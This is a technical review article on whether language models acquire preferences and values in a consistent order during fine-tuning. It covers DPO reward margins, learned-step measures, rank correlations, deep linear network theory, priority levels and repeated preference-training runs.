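# Do Language Models Acquire Values in a Consistent and Predictable Order During Fine-Tuning?

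## What the question asks and how learning order is measured

Fine-tuning is further training that changes how a trained language model behaves. AI companies use it to turn a program that only continues text into an assistant that answers questions, declines some requests and keeps to a certain tone. The model acquires these habits at different times. It might drop a rambling style within a few dozen updates, begin to decline dangerous requests several hundred updates later, and never learn to admit when it does not know something. If every run of the same procedure followed the same sequence and ended with the same result, developers could check a new model against known milestones. Otherwise, they would have to monitor each run separately and might not know what an early sign of trouble meant.

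### From pretraining to a finished assistant

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word or word fragment across an enormous body of text. This gives it wide knowledge but no settled way of using it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should know about the misconception, but it shouldn't assert it in half of its answers on the subject.

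The fine-tuning stages that follow are collectively called post-training. The first is usually supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce example answers. The next is preference optimisation, which uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one answer in each pair marked as better by a person or another model.

A run is one complete execution of a training procedure. It consists of many steps, each of which adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) slightly in response to a small batch of examples. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved partway through a run. The seed is the number that fixes the run's random choices. In pretraining, these include the initial weights. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights, so the seed mostly determines the order of the data, along with the starting values of any small component the developer adds. *Do Deep Networks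 Forget Initialization?* (2026) cites earlier work on BERT, a small language model, in which weight initialisation and data order each contributed to the differences between fine-tuned runs.

Even a fixed seed does not reproduce a run exactly. *LODESTAR* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning to train part of a question-answering system, includes a second run on the identical training file. Its average score was 0.5333 instead of 0.5343, because the hardware added rounded numbers in a different order and the sampled answers varied. A new seed, which changed only the grouping and order of the training questions, moved the score about five times as much. These differences in average score are small, but two runs with the same average can still differ in which questions they get right.

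### Three questions that are easy to run together

"Do models acquire values in a predictable order?" can mean at least three things. The first is whether separate runs learn values in the same order. The second is whether the runs end with the same values, which involves comparing only the finished models. The third is whether a checkpoint midway through a run predicts the final result, which requires comparing that checkpoint with a later one from the same run.

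Alignment researchers discuss the last two in terms of path dependence, meaning how sensitive the final model is to the details and sequence of its training. If path dependence is high, small early differences push each run towards one of several stable outcomes, where it stays. Finished models then differ from each other, but a checkpoint is a good guide to how its own run will end. If path dependence is low, all runs finish alike whatever happened early on, and late training may remove structures that looked permanent. Another finished run is then a good guide to the outcome, while the checkpoint may be a bad one. This suggests a trade-off between consistency across runs and consistency within a run, but nobody has shown that the trade-off is unavoidable. If the pretrained model already determines the outcome, runs could agree both with each other and with their own checkpoints.

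Answering "yes" to one of these questions does not settle the others. Learning order is measured only on the examples tested, so two runs could master the same few hundred preference pairs at the same steps and still respond differently to a request unlike any of those pairs. Models can also learn examples in a different order and reach similar accuracy. In *When Do Curricula Work?*, Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020) trained image classifiers on thousands of different orderings of their data. Showing the hardest images first made the networks learn hard images sooner, but their best final accuracy hardly differed from that of ordinary shuffled training.

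Two models that score alike at one checkpoint may still respond differently to the same later training. The clearest evidence comes from *Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026), which compared six copies of a partly pretrained model with a billion parameters. Each copy finished pretraining on a different 500 million tokens of text. One copy got ordinary web text, and another got text about harmful requests and how to criticise unsafe answers to them. All six then went through identical supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and preference optimisation. After SFT, the web copy and the safety copy were within about a point of each other on refusing harmful requests, following instructions and general capability. Preference optimisation then lowered the refusal rate by 32.2 percentage points in the web copy and 24.0 in the safety copy.

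This result shows that two checkpoints can match on every test a developer is likely to run and still respond differently to further training. The models were small and their pretraining differed, and the effect almost disappeared when the last window was tiny compared with the earlier training. The result does not show that ordinary reruns with a new seed differ in this way.

Testing a half-trained model for a trait such as deceptiveness is useful only if the result carries over to the finished model. The half-trained model may be simpler and easier to examine, but a reorganisation late in training could make the result invalid. Grokking, in which a network begins to generalise long after it has fitted its training data, is the usual example of how this might happen.

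Early intervention depends on the same persistence, but it also requires early traits to cause later ones. Even if a model's traits at an early checkpoint predict its final traits, the pretrained weights and the training data might produce both, and then further training will undo a correction made halfway through. If the early traits do cause the later ones, correcting the early model also corrects the final one. Researchers can't distinguish these cases by observing training runs, so they have to change a model partway through training and check whether the change lasts.

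### The DPO loss and the implicit reward margin

To determine when a model learned a preference, researchers need a quantity they can compute at every training step. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, produces one as a by-product.

The older approach first trains a separate reward model, which scores answers, and then uses reinforcement learning to raise the score while penalising the language model for straying from its starting point. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that this problem has a known best solution. If $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the best model gives that answer the probability

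$$\pi_r(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen starting model, usually the one that SFT produced. The positive constant $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the model near that start, and $Z(x)$ scales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Turning the formula round gives the reward in terms of the model: $r(x,y) = \beta\,[\log \pi_r(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x) + \log Z(x)]$. The term with $Z(x)$ is hard to compute, but it is the same for both answers to a prompt, and so it drops out when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains is the implicit reward margin,

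$$m_\theta = \beta\,[\,g_\theta(y_w) - g_\theta(y_l)\,], \qquad g_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x),$$

where $g_\theta(y)$ is how far training has raised the log-probability of answer $y$, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\theta$ stands for its weights, $y_w$ is the preferred answer (the "winner") and $y_l$ the rejected one. The DPO loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \sigma(m_\theta)\right].$$

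The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over the pairs in the dataset $\mathcal{D}$, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The function $\sigma$ comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a standard assumption that the probability of one answer being preferred to another depends only on the difference between their rewards.

At the first step, the model in training is identical to the starting model, so every margin is 0 and the loss on every pair is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Training raises the margins. Each pair's effect on the weights is proportional to $\sigma(-m_\theta)$, which is one half at the start and shrinks as the pair's margin grows, so the pairs that the model still ranks wrongly have the largest effect.

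The margin measures change since the start of training, not which answer is currently more likely. Suppose the starting model gives the preferred answer a log-probability of −150 and the rejected answer −100, and after some training these fall to −155 and −145. With $\beta = 0.01$, the margin is $0.01 \times (-5 + 45) = 0.4$. The model has "learned" the preference in this sense, even though the preferred answer has become less likely than it was and is still less likely than the rejected one.

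### The learned step

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, turn the margin into a date. Writing $m_t$ for a pair's margin after step $t$, they define its learned step as

$$\text{LS}(x, y_w, y_l) = \min\{\,t^* : m_t > \delta \ \text{ for all } t > t^*\,\},$$

with the threshold $\delta$ set at 0.4. A margin of 0.4 corresponds to a probability of about 60% that the implicit reward ranks the pair correctly. With $\beta$ at 0.01, the value in their main alignment experiments, it takes a shift of 40 units of log-probability between the two answers, which sounds enormous but comes to 0.2 per word fragment if 200 fragments share it.

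The definition requires the margin to stay above the threshold for all later steps, so a pair that first crosses it at step 100, falls back at step 700 and recovers for good after step 720 has a learned step of 720. Nobody can know a pair's learned step until the run ends, and a longer run could change it. A pair whose margin is below the threshold at the last step has no learned step.

Wu and colleagues had used an earlier measure, the learned iteration, which is the first training pass from which a classifier always labels an image correctly. Gao and colleagues replaced correct labels with the reward margin. More importantly, they compute the learned step only on pairs held out of training.

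Learning order is measured on held-out pairs to separate it from presentation order. Learning order is the order in which the model comes to get examples right, and presentation order is the order in which the training procedure shows them. When a model trains on a pair, its margin on that pair tends to jump, so the learned step of a training pair would partly reflect when the pair was shown. Two runs with the same shuffling could then agree just because they shared a schedule. On a held-out pair, the margin can rise only if the model generalises from other pairs. Presentation order can still affect held-out pairs indirectly. For example, if a dataset kept all its arithmetic for the end, the model would learn held-out arithmetic pairs late as well. Shuffling the data randomly, and differently in each run, removes most of this effect.

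The order in which training data is presented has its own effects, which can be mistaken for evidence about learning order if they aren't controlled for. *Commutator Memory* (2026) compares models trained on the same total data from two sources, but in opposite orders. The resulting weights differ, and a direction computed from the base model's gradients was enough to identify which model had which order in 92% of cases across four language models, compared with 50% by chance. This trace decays with further training. *Fresh in memory* (2025) finds that order also leaves a trace in a model's internal activity, which simple classifiers could use to distinguish, with about 85% accuracy, whether an 8-billion-parameter model was trained on an item in the first or last of six fine-tuning stages.

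Traces of this kind need not change behaviour, but the order of the training text sometimes does. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026), one way of sorting the text lowered accuracy on one grammatical construction by about 14 points on average compared with random order, and another way raised accuracy on a different construction by about 9. Scores on most of the grammar tests barely changed. In the experiment by Lu and colleagues, the safety text protected refusal only when it came last.

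### A worked example of agreement between runs

Once each pair has a learned step in each run, the usual way to compare two runs is Spearman's rank correlation, written $\rho$, which uses only the order of the steps. A value of 1 means identical rankings, 0 means no relation, and −1 means one ranking is the other reversed. With $n$ pairs and no ties, $\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$, where $d$ is the difference between a pair's ranks in the two runs.

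Take five held-out pairs and two runs:

| Pair | Learned step, run A | Learned step, run B | Rank in A | Rank in B | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 60 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 90 | 80 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 150 | 400 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 300 | 210 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | never | never | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 2, so $\rho = 1 - 12/120 = 0.9$, which looks like strong agreement. Dropping pair 1, which both runs learned almost at once, and pair 5, which neither learned, leaves three pairs. Their squared differences still add up to 2, but $\rho$ falls to $1 - 12/24 = 0.5$. A random ordering of three items does at least that well half the time.

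The problem gets worse as the number of pairs that neither run learns increases. If we add four more such pairs and tie all five for last place, $\rho$ rises to 0.98, even though the runs still disagree about pairs 3 and 4 as much as before.

The 0.9 correlation is still accurate. Some pairs are easier than others, and two training runs agree on which. But developers are mostly interested in the items in the middle of the range, which a model might or might not have acquired by a given checkpoint. The correlation over the whole range can be high even when agreement in the middle is close to chance. Gao and colleagues report a remarkably consistent order across repeated preference-training runs, but how useful that is to a developer depends partly on where in the range the runs agree.

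### Other choices that move the number

The threshold for counting a skill as learned can affect the measured order as much as the data does. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked when models of several families learned simple skills such as copying, forming plurals and translating during pretraining. When they counted a skill as learned at 50% accuracy, the average rank correlation between models was 0.86. With the same models and checkpoints, the average fell to 0.53 when the threshold was half of each model's own best score, and for one pair of models it was below 0.1. Liu and colleagues suggest that relative thresholds mislead because a weak model whose accuracy peaks at 10% reaches its threshold at 5%, when it still can't do the task.

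That is plausible, but some of the drop from 0.86 to 0.53 could also come from losing ties for last place. They put every skill that a model never learns into one shared last place, which is what raised the toy example to 0.98. A relative threshold leaves almost no skills there, because any model that gets a task right at all will at some point reach half of its own best score.

Researchers can also measure learning time without a fixed threshold. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, fit an S-shaped curve to the model's loss on each word fragment and take the centre of the drop as the learning time. This suits items whose loss drops only once, as was true of most items in their study. An item that improves, worsens and improves again still gets only one learning time, and items that never improve need a separate category.

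Fine-tuning runs that begin from the same pretrained model share almost all of their training. If they learn preferences in the same order, that order may come from the pretrained model and depend little on the preference data, and a different base model might produce a different order. More seeds will not settle this, because every seed starts from the same weights. A shared start does not guarantee agreement either. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) reports that language models fine-tuned from one checkpoint can settle in separate basins, which are regions of good solutions with a ridge of worse ones between them, and that the ridge is higher when the runs diverge earlier. However, models in separate basins differ in their weights and may still give much the same answers.

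### What counts as a value, and what a preference pair teaches

So far, "learning" has meant getting preference pairs right. A value is a stable tendency in what a model endorses or chooses, and researchers have to infer it from the model's answers. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) uses 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration and abortion. The questions call for a judgement, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", rather than a fact, such as "What is the current immigration rate?" The model answers each question five times, and a second model, GPT-4o, estimates the probability that each answer supports, opposes or stays neutral on the topic. The model's value on a topic is the average of these probabilities across all the questions on that topic. For immigration, averages of 0.6 support, 0.3 neutral and 0.1 oppose would count as a pro-immigration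 value.

Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications by hand and agreed with 92%, which supports the labelling. The measure does not test whether a model that supports something in conversation would also act on it when carrying out a task, and an average over 50 questions can hide cases where a model's stance reverses when the wording changes. The measure can still be used on any checkpoint, and it does not depend on which preference pairs the developer collected.

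Bhatia and colleagues found that the preferred and rejected answers in standard preference datasets express nearly identical values. A model could therefore learn every such pair, each at an identifiable training step, without changing its position on immigration.

A model trained on preference pairs often learns style rather than values. In one of the three easiest pairs that Gao and colleagues print, the prompt asks whether two questions about the pH of rainwater are paraphrases. The preferred answer says yes and explains why, while the rejected answer is written in the voice of an excited toddler, with giggles and bouncing. The rejected answers in the other two pairs use the same voice. Among the hardest pairs, the pattern is reversed. The preferred reply to a question about World Cup tickets includes "Oh my gosh!", and the rejected reply is a plain "Yes." A model that has learned to avoid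 baby talk will get pairs like the rainwater one right early, and will get pairs like the World Cup one wrong for as long as the habit lasts. These few examples come from one dataset, so they cannot show how much of the overall order is due to style. But the step at which a model learns such a pair does not show when it acquired helpfulness or honesty.

*Selective Tie Learning* (2026) explains why DPO permits this. It divides the features of an answer into core features, which determine the preference, and spurious features, which only correlate with it in the training data. The loss contains only the total difference between the two answers, so the model can reduce it by using either kind of feature. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), drawing on an analysis by Moya and colleagues, adds that if preferred and rejected answers differ in style on average, the model starts to learn that difference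 from the first gradient step. Developers can make the problem worse by taking every preferred answer from one model and every rejected answer from another, because the pairs then also reflect the two models' different habits. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) compared data of this kind with data from a larger pool of models and an external judge, and the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly during training differed by about 27% between them.

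One remedy is to include pairs that state the same fact in different styles, as Style-Debiased DPO does to try to cancel the average difference. But where good content and a certain style tend to occur together, the style still gets some of the credit for the content, and a learned step computed on those pairs will reflect both.

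## Theory of why some preferences are learned before others

If separate runs learn preferences in the same order, the cause must be something the runs share: the data, the starting model, or the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes). Nobody can solve the equations for training a full language model, but researchers have solved them for some much simpler networks, where the order of learning has a clear cause.

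### Deep linear networks learn strong patterns first

A deep linear network multiplies its input by two or more weight matrices in a row, with no nonlinear function between them. A single matrix could compute the same outputs, but the extra layers change how the network learns because each layer's gradient depends on the weights of the others. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, derived exact learning curves for a special class of starting weights.

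*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) illustrates the result with a network that learns facts about a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, such as which of them can move, fly or swim. The singular value decomposition, a standard matrix technique, splits these facts into modes. Each mode links a group of items to the properties that go with them. One mode separates animals from plants, and a finer one separates the bird from the fish. The more of the data a mode explains, the greater its strength $s$, so the animal-plant mode is stronger than the bird-fish mode.

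Suppose the inputs are uncorrelated and the weights start out small and lined up with the modes. The modes then develop independently, and two numbers describe each one: $a$, its connection from the input to the middle layer, and $b$, its connection from there to the output. The product $u = ab$ is the amount of the mode that the network has learned, and training should bring it to $s$. Gradient descent on the squared error gives

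$$\tau \frac{da}{dt} = b\,(s-u), \qquad \tau \frac{db}{dt} = a\,(s-u),$$

where $\tau$ is the inverse of the learning rate. The growth of $a$ is multiplied by $b$ and the growth of $b$ by $a$, so a mode with both near zero hardly moves at first. If $a = b$, the product rule turns the two equations into one:

$$\tau \frac{du}{dt} = 2u\,(s-u).$$

While $u$ is small, it grows exponentially at the rate $2s/\tau$, so a strong mode takes off sooner. The time from a small starting value $\varepsilon$ to within $\varepsilon$ of the target is

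$$t \approx \frac{\tau}{s}\,\ln\frac{s}{\varepsilon}.$$

Learning time is inversely proportional to strength, apart from the logarithmic factor. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, a mode of strength 4 takes about $2.1\tau$ and a mode of strength 1 takes about $6.9\tau$. Saxe and colleagues found the formula to be a reasonable approximation both in 100 simulations from small random weights and in a network with a nonlinear middle layer, although they warn that the match with nonlinear networks probably depends on the task. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) extends predictions of the order and timing of learning to a wider class of two-layer networks.

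The $1/s$ rule requires a network with more than one weight matrix and small initial weights. With only one weight matrix, each mode starting at zero follows $u(t) = s\,(1 - e^{-t/\tau})$, so every mode reaches half its final strength at the same time, $0.69\tau$. Fine-tuning starts from a pretrained model whose weights are far from zero, so the rule does not automatically apply.

However, even a single layer produces an order if the threshold is absolute. The mode of strength 4 passes the value 0.4 at about $0.11\tau$, and the mode of strength 1 passes it at about $0.51\tau$. In preference training, the learned step that Gao and colleagues use also has an absolute threshold, a margin of 0.4, so a strong preference can pass it first without having reached a larger fraction of its final margin.

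Deep linear networks are also temporarily wrong about some facts during training. In the animal example, the network's estimate that a salmon can fly rises and later falls. The network first learns what is true of living things on average, then how animals differ from plants. The estimate rises because one of the two animals flies, and it falls only when the network learns the weaker mode that separates birds from fish. Saxe and colleagues prove that this rise and fall never happens in the one-layer network. In the deep one, it happens for any fact on which strong and weak modes push the estimate in opposite directions, even though the training data never change.

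### Preference distinguishability

*Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback* (Im and Li, 2024) was an early attempt to work out the order in which models learn preferences during preference training. It used statements that the AI company Anthropic had collected for a large set of personas, meaning traits, beliefs and goals. Each persona has 500 statements that fit it and 500 that contradict it. The prompt asks whether the statement is something the model would say, and direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model to prefer "Yes" for statements that fit the persona and "No" for those that contradict it.

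To make the mathematics manageable, Im and Li trained only the last layer, the matrix $W_U$ that turns the model's final internal state into scores for each possible next word. The rest of the model is frozen, so every statement $x$ has a fixed internal state $g(x)$, a list of $d$ numbers. Preference distinguishability is the distance between the average state of the "Yes" statements, $\mu_+$, and that of the "No" statements, $\mu_-$. Im and Li write it as a power of $d$:

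$$\|\mu_+ - \mu_-\| = d^{\Delta}.$$

For a model with 4,096 numbers in its internal state, such as the Llama-2-7B model used in the experiments, $\Delta = 1/4$ is a distance of 8 and $\Delta = 1/2$ is a distance of 64. A persona scores high if the pretrained model already represents its two kinds of statement very differently. Agreeableness scores high, while the representations of the two kinds of statement overlap for belief in total utilitarianism (the view that the best outcome has the largest sum of wellbeing).

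Theorem 4.1 concerns how far the last layer can move. If the internal states are not too large or too spread out, then with high probability the weights after $t$ steps of gradient descent satisfy

$$\|W_U(t) - W_U(0)\| \le 6\,\beta'\,\eta\, t\, d^{\,\Delta - 1/2}.$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\beta'$ is DPO's constant $\beta$ multiplied by $\sqrt{d}$. The limit grows in proportion to the number of steps and to the distinguishability.

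### The priority level

The theorem covers one behaviour at a time. For several behaviours trained together, Im and Li calculated what the first update does to each. Let $b_i$ be the average internal state of behaviour $i$'s "Yes" statements minus that of its "No" statements. Every pair starts with the same weight of one half in the gradient. With equal amounts of data for each of the $m$ behaviours, the update adds $\frac{\eta\beta}{4}\,\bar b$ to the row of $W_U$ for "Yes" and subtracts the same amount from the row for "No", where

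$$\bar b = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} b_i.$$

A statement's score for "Yes" over "No" therefore shifts by $\frac{\eta\beta}{2}\,\bar b\cdot g(x)$. To get the change in a behaviour's average margin, multiply this by $\beta$ and average over its statements, counting a rise as good for "Yes" statements and bad for "No" statements. The result is $\frac{\eta\beta^2}{4}\,\bar b\cdot b_i$. Only the dot product differs between behaviours. Im and Li rescale it and call it the priority level:

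$$P_i = \frac{\bar b\cdot b_i}{\|\bar b\|\,\|b_*\|},$$

where $b_*$ is the longest of the difference vectors.

In an invented example with vectors $b_1 = (4, 0)$ and $b_2 = (0, 1)$, the mean is $(2, 0.5)$, which has length 2.06. The priorities are then $P_1 = 8/(2.06 \times 4) \approx 0.97$ and $P_2 = 0.5/(2.06 \times 4) \approx 0.06$. The first vector is four times as long as the second, but its priority is sixteen times as high. Distinguishability affects priority in two ways, because a longer vector shifts the shared update towards its own direction and also gains more from any update in that direction.

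Now add a third behaviour, $b_3 = (-1, 1)$, which partly opposes the first. The mean becomes $(1, 0.67)$.

| Behaviour | Difference vector | Priority with two behaviours | Priority with three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 0) | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | – | −0.07 |

The third priority is negative, so the first update makes the model worse at behaviour 3, even though a third of the data teaches it. Behaviour 2's priority more than doubles because training on the newly added behaviour also moves the model towards behaviour 2. A behaviour's place in the order therefore depends on what else is in the dataset.

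### The experiments on Llama-2-7B

Im and Li first trained the last layer on five personas of increasing distinguishability: average utilitarianism, willingness to build an AI with different goals, a wish to keep options open, a wish not to have one's memory erased, and Buddhism. The loss fell faster for more distinguishable personas. The weights moved away from their starting values at a steady rate, which was also higher for more distinguishable personas.

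Each of these curves comes from a separate training run on one persona, so they show differences in learning speed but not competition within a run. Im and Li tested competition by training a model on two behaviours at once. One pair had a large gap in priority (acting as if one wants to help humans without caring about it, and risk seeking), and the other had a small gap (a desire to influence the world, and belief in Islam). In both pairs, the model learned the higher-priority behaviour faster, and the pair with the larger priority gap also had the larger gap in loss.

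The last-layer runs with pairs are a weak test of what happens later in training. The losses started at 0.693 and, after six passes through the data, none was below about 0.67, which corresponds to an average margin of around 0.05. Every pair therefore still has almost the same weight in the gradient as at the first step, so a formula for the first step should still work.

Im and Li's runs that trained all of the model's parameters are more informative. They used AdamW, a common optimiser that rescales the update to each weight, instead of the plain gradient descent in the theorems. Within one pass over the data, some losses fell to about 0.2, far outside the range where the first step is a good guide. The model still learned the more distinguishable personas faster, on both training and test statements. The curves for the pair with the large priority gap still separated, and the other pair's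 curves stayed close together. The speed difference between personas also held for values of $\beta$ from 0.001 to 1, and the main results held on a second model, Mistral-7B. These results support the basic idea decently, but the evidence from within a single run comes from two pairs of behaviours per model.

### How far the argument reaches

Theorem 4.1 gives a higher upper bound on weight change for more distinguishable behaviours, but this does not prove that those behaviours change the weights faster. Im and Li derive a lower bound while proving another theorem, under tighter conditions on the spread of the internal states and for a limited number of steps. There the row for "Yes" moves by at least $\frac{1}{16}\beta'\eta t\, d^{\Delta-1/2}$. The matching upper bound has 3 in place of $\frac{1}{16}$, making it 48 times larger. If one behaviour is ten times as distinguishable as another,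 the bounds alone therefore cannot establish which one moves the weights faster. Support for a finer order has to come from the priority formula and the experiments.

The priority formula is exact, but only for the first update. Im and Li (2024), in *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?*, follow the margins further. With the last layer training and one-word answers, the margin $m_j$ of pair $j$ obeys

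$$\tau\,\frac{dm_j}{dt} = \frac{\beta^2}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \sigma(-m_i)\, C_{ij},$$

where $N$ is the number of pairs and $C_{ij}$ measures how much training on pair $i$ helps pair $j$. It is large if the two prompts have similar internal states and the same preferred and rejected answers, and negative if similar prompts call for opposite answers. The $C_{ij}$ never change, so only the shrinking weights $\sigma(-m_i)$ can alter the balance between pairs.

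If each behaviour in the invented example acts like a single pair with the difference vector given above, the equation gives the path of the third behaviour's margin. It falls at first because the first behaviour dominates the update. But the first behaviour's margin rises quickly and its weight shrinks. Once the first margin reaches about 0.5, the third stops falling, and it is back to zero before the first reaches 1. A developer who tested the model early would see the third behaviour getting worse and might wrongly conclude that the data weren't teaching it.

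Such reversals may be rare in this dataset. Im and Li examined the internal states of Llama-3.1-8B on a sample of the same personas. After they subtracted a component common to all the statements, the personas' directions were nearly unrelated. If the difference vectors are also nearly unrelated, strongly negative priorities should be rare, and the order should mostly follow distinguishability. Preferences that conflict, such as answering fully and refusing dangerous requests, could behave differently.

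The second paper also proves that margins grow more slowly as a dataset covers more values, which Im and Li confirmed by training on 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 personas, with the last layer alone and with the full model. The proof can't predict which values are learned first, because it assumes that every value has the same amount of data and a difference vector of the same length. It does help explain why a model may never reverse some of its preferences. At the end of the period the proof covers, no training margin exceeds $\log 3$, about 1.1. With $\beta = 0.1$, a model that began more than $3^{10}$ (about 59,000) times as likely to give the rejected answer as the preferred one will still favour the rejected answer at that point, even though its margin is positive.

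One of the two assumptions that separate this theory from ordinary preference training is the yes/no format. Distinguishability is the distance between the group of prompts that should get "Yes" and the group that should get "No". An ordinary preference pair has one prompt and two long answers, so the definition doesn't directly apply. Im and Li derive an equation for longer answers with similar terms for the overlap between internal states, but it also contains the model's current word probabilities, which shift throughout training. They offer no comparable guarantee for longer answers.

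The other assumption is that the internal states stay fixed. In full fine-tuning they change, and so do the $C_{ij}$. Im and Li's plots show the "Yes" and "No" groups moving further apart during DPO. As a result, a model they had already trained on a persona learned the reversed labels faster than the base model did. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) makes the related point that the similarity between the gradients of the two answers in a pair affects how DPO changes their probabilities, and can change from step to step. The first update would be a better guide if full fine-tuning behaved as if these similarities were constant. According to *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026), it does not always do so, but a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model can keep it behaving that way.

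### What the theory implies for repeated runs

The difference vectors come from the pretrained model and the dataset, so a developer could compute every priority before training begins. The seed does not appear in the formula. It matters only because real training uses small batches sampled from the data, and each batch's average difference vector varies around $\bar b$ in a way that depends on the seed.

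In deep linear networks, this kind of noise changes the timing of learning but not the order. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) trained a six-layer network to copy a target with five modes. With random batches, the network learned the modes in the same order as with noise-free gradients, strongest first, but took longer to learn each one. Their derivation assumes that the weights are aligned with the modes and balanced between layers, but their experiments gave qualitatively similar results without those assumptions.

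In the formula of Saxe and colleagues, stronger modes are learned first unless two modes are nearly equal in strength, because a mode's starting value affects its timing only through a logarithm. If two modes of strength 1.1 and 1.0 both start at 0.001, the stronger one reaches half its final strength first, but it would come second if it started at half that value. A mode of strength 4 would have to start about 250 million times lower to fall behind a mode of strength 1. The same preferences should therefore come early or late in every run, while the order of neighbouring preferences should vary. Gao and colleagues report a consistent order across preference-training runs, which fits this prediction but would also fit any account in which some pairs are much easier than others.

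Saxe and colleagues note that the only stable stopping point for a linear network is the best available solution, so every run ends up computing the same function. A mid-run checkpoint is a poor guide to that final function where weak modes matter, as in the flying salmon example. Language models have no guarantee that different runs will end at the same function.

Changing something that enters the priority formula, such as the base model, would be a sharper test than running more seeds. Im and Li did not directly compare the order in which their two models learned behaviours, but their example of a highly distinguishable persona was Buddhism for Llama-2-7B and a willingness to trade with other AIs for Mistral-7B. Adding or removing a behaviour should also shift the priorities of the others, as it did in the table.

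Changing the optimiser can reverse the order. Muon, a newer optimiser, makes all the independent directions in a weight update equally large. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) analyses a simplified version of it on deep linear networks. In this setting, all modes grow at the same speed, so the weak ones, which have less far to go, finish first. The time to learn a mode of strength $s$ is proportional to $\sqrt{s}$, so a mode of strength 4 takes twice as long as a mode of strength 1.

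They then tested the full version on an image classifier, using handwritten digits with one extra bright pixel whose position also indicated the digit. Under ordinary gradient descent, the network relied on the digit's shape for much of training and began using the pixel late. Under Muon, it used both from early on. When later given images in which the shape and the pixel indicated different digits, the network trained with gradient descent mostly followed the shape, while the one trained with Muon mostly followed the pixel. Muon has already been used to train systems including the large language model DeepSeek-V4, but Im and Li's experiments used only gradient descent and AdamW. An order measured with those optimisers may not hold for a model fine-tuned with Muon.

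## Repeated preference-training runs compared example by example

The theory predicts that models trained in separate runs will learn the same preferences early and the same ones late, though preferences of similar strength may swap places. Gao and colleagues tested this more directly than anyone else has. They trained models many times on preference pairs and recorded when the model in each run learned each pair in the same held-out set.

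### Forty runs on the same 300 pairs

The pairs came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 61,000 prompts, each with two answers. Language models rated the answers, and the higher-rated one counts as preferred and the other as rejected. Gao and colleagues trained four models with between 2 and 9 billion parameters on ten different subsets of the data each, with different random seeds, for 40 runs in total. The runs used DPO with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources because it freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them.

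They computed the learned step for 300 test pairs, with the margin threshold at 0.4, and got values from 1 to 948. They then compared the runs by the rank correlation between the learned steps in every two runs, and by the overlap between the runs' hardest halves. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of pairs in both halves divided by the number in at least one of them. Two random halves of 150 pairs each would share about 75, giving a similarity of 75/225, or 0.33. Two halves that shared 120 pairs would have a similarity of 120/180, or 0.67.

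The overlap is a useful check because it depends mostly on pairs of medium difficulty, while very easy and very hard pairs can inflate a rank correlation. If difficulty follows a bell curve, then even with a rank correlation of 0.9, about one pair in seven falls in the hard half of one run and the easy half of the other.

Gao and colleagues plot these comparisons but give no figure for the agreement between runs. They describe the order as consistent across runs of the same model, and the overlap between hard halves as consistently high. This is good evidence that the order stays much the same with a new seed and a new sample of the data.

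This consistency across runs is weaker evidence for the explanation that each pair has its own underlying difficulty. Subsets of one dataset contain roughly the same mixture of tasks and styles. In Im and Li's formula, a behaviour's priority depends on the average direction of all the training data, which would hardly change from one large random subset to another. A pair might come early in all ten runs because every subset contained many pairs like it. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to change the mixture, for example by tripling the share of arithmetic, and see whether held-out arithmetic pairs moved forward.

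### Validation loss as a cheap substitute

Finding learned steps takes a lot of computation because the model has to score every held-out pair after every update. For all 61,000 pairs and 948 updates, that would be about 58 million evaluations. Gao and colleagues therefore looked for a measure that needs only the finished model, and chose the validation loss, which is the DPO loss on a pair left out of training.

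To get each pair's difficulty score, they split the dataset randomly in half, train one model on each half, and measure each model's loss on the half it did not see. They do this three times with new splits and average the three losses for each pair. This takes only about 183,000 evaluations, plus training the six models.

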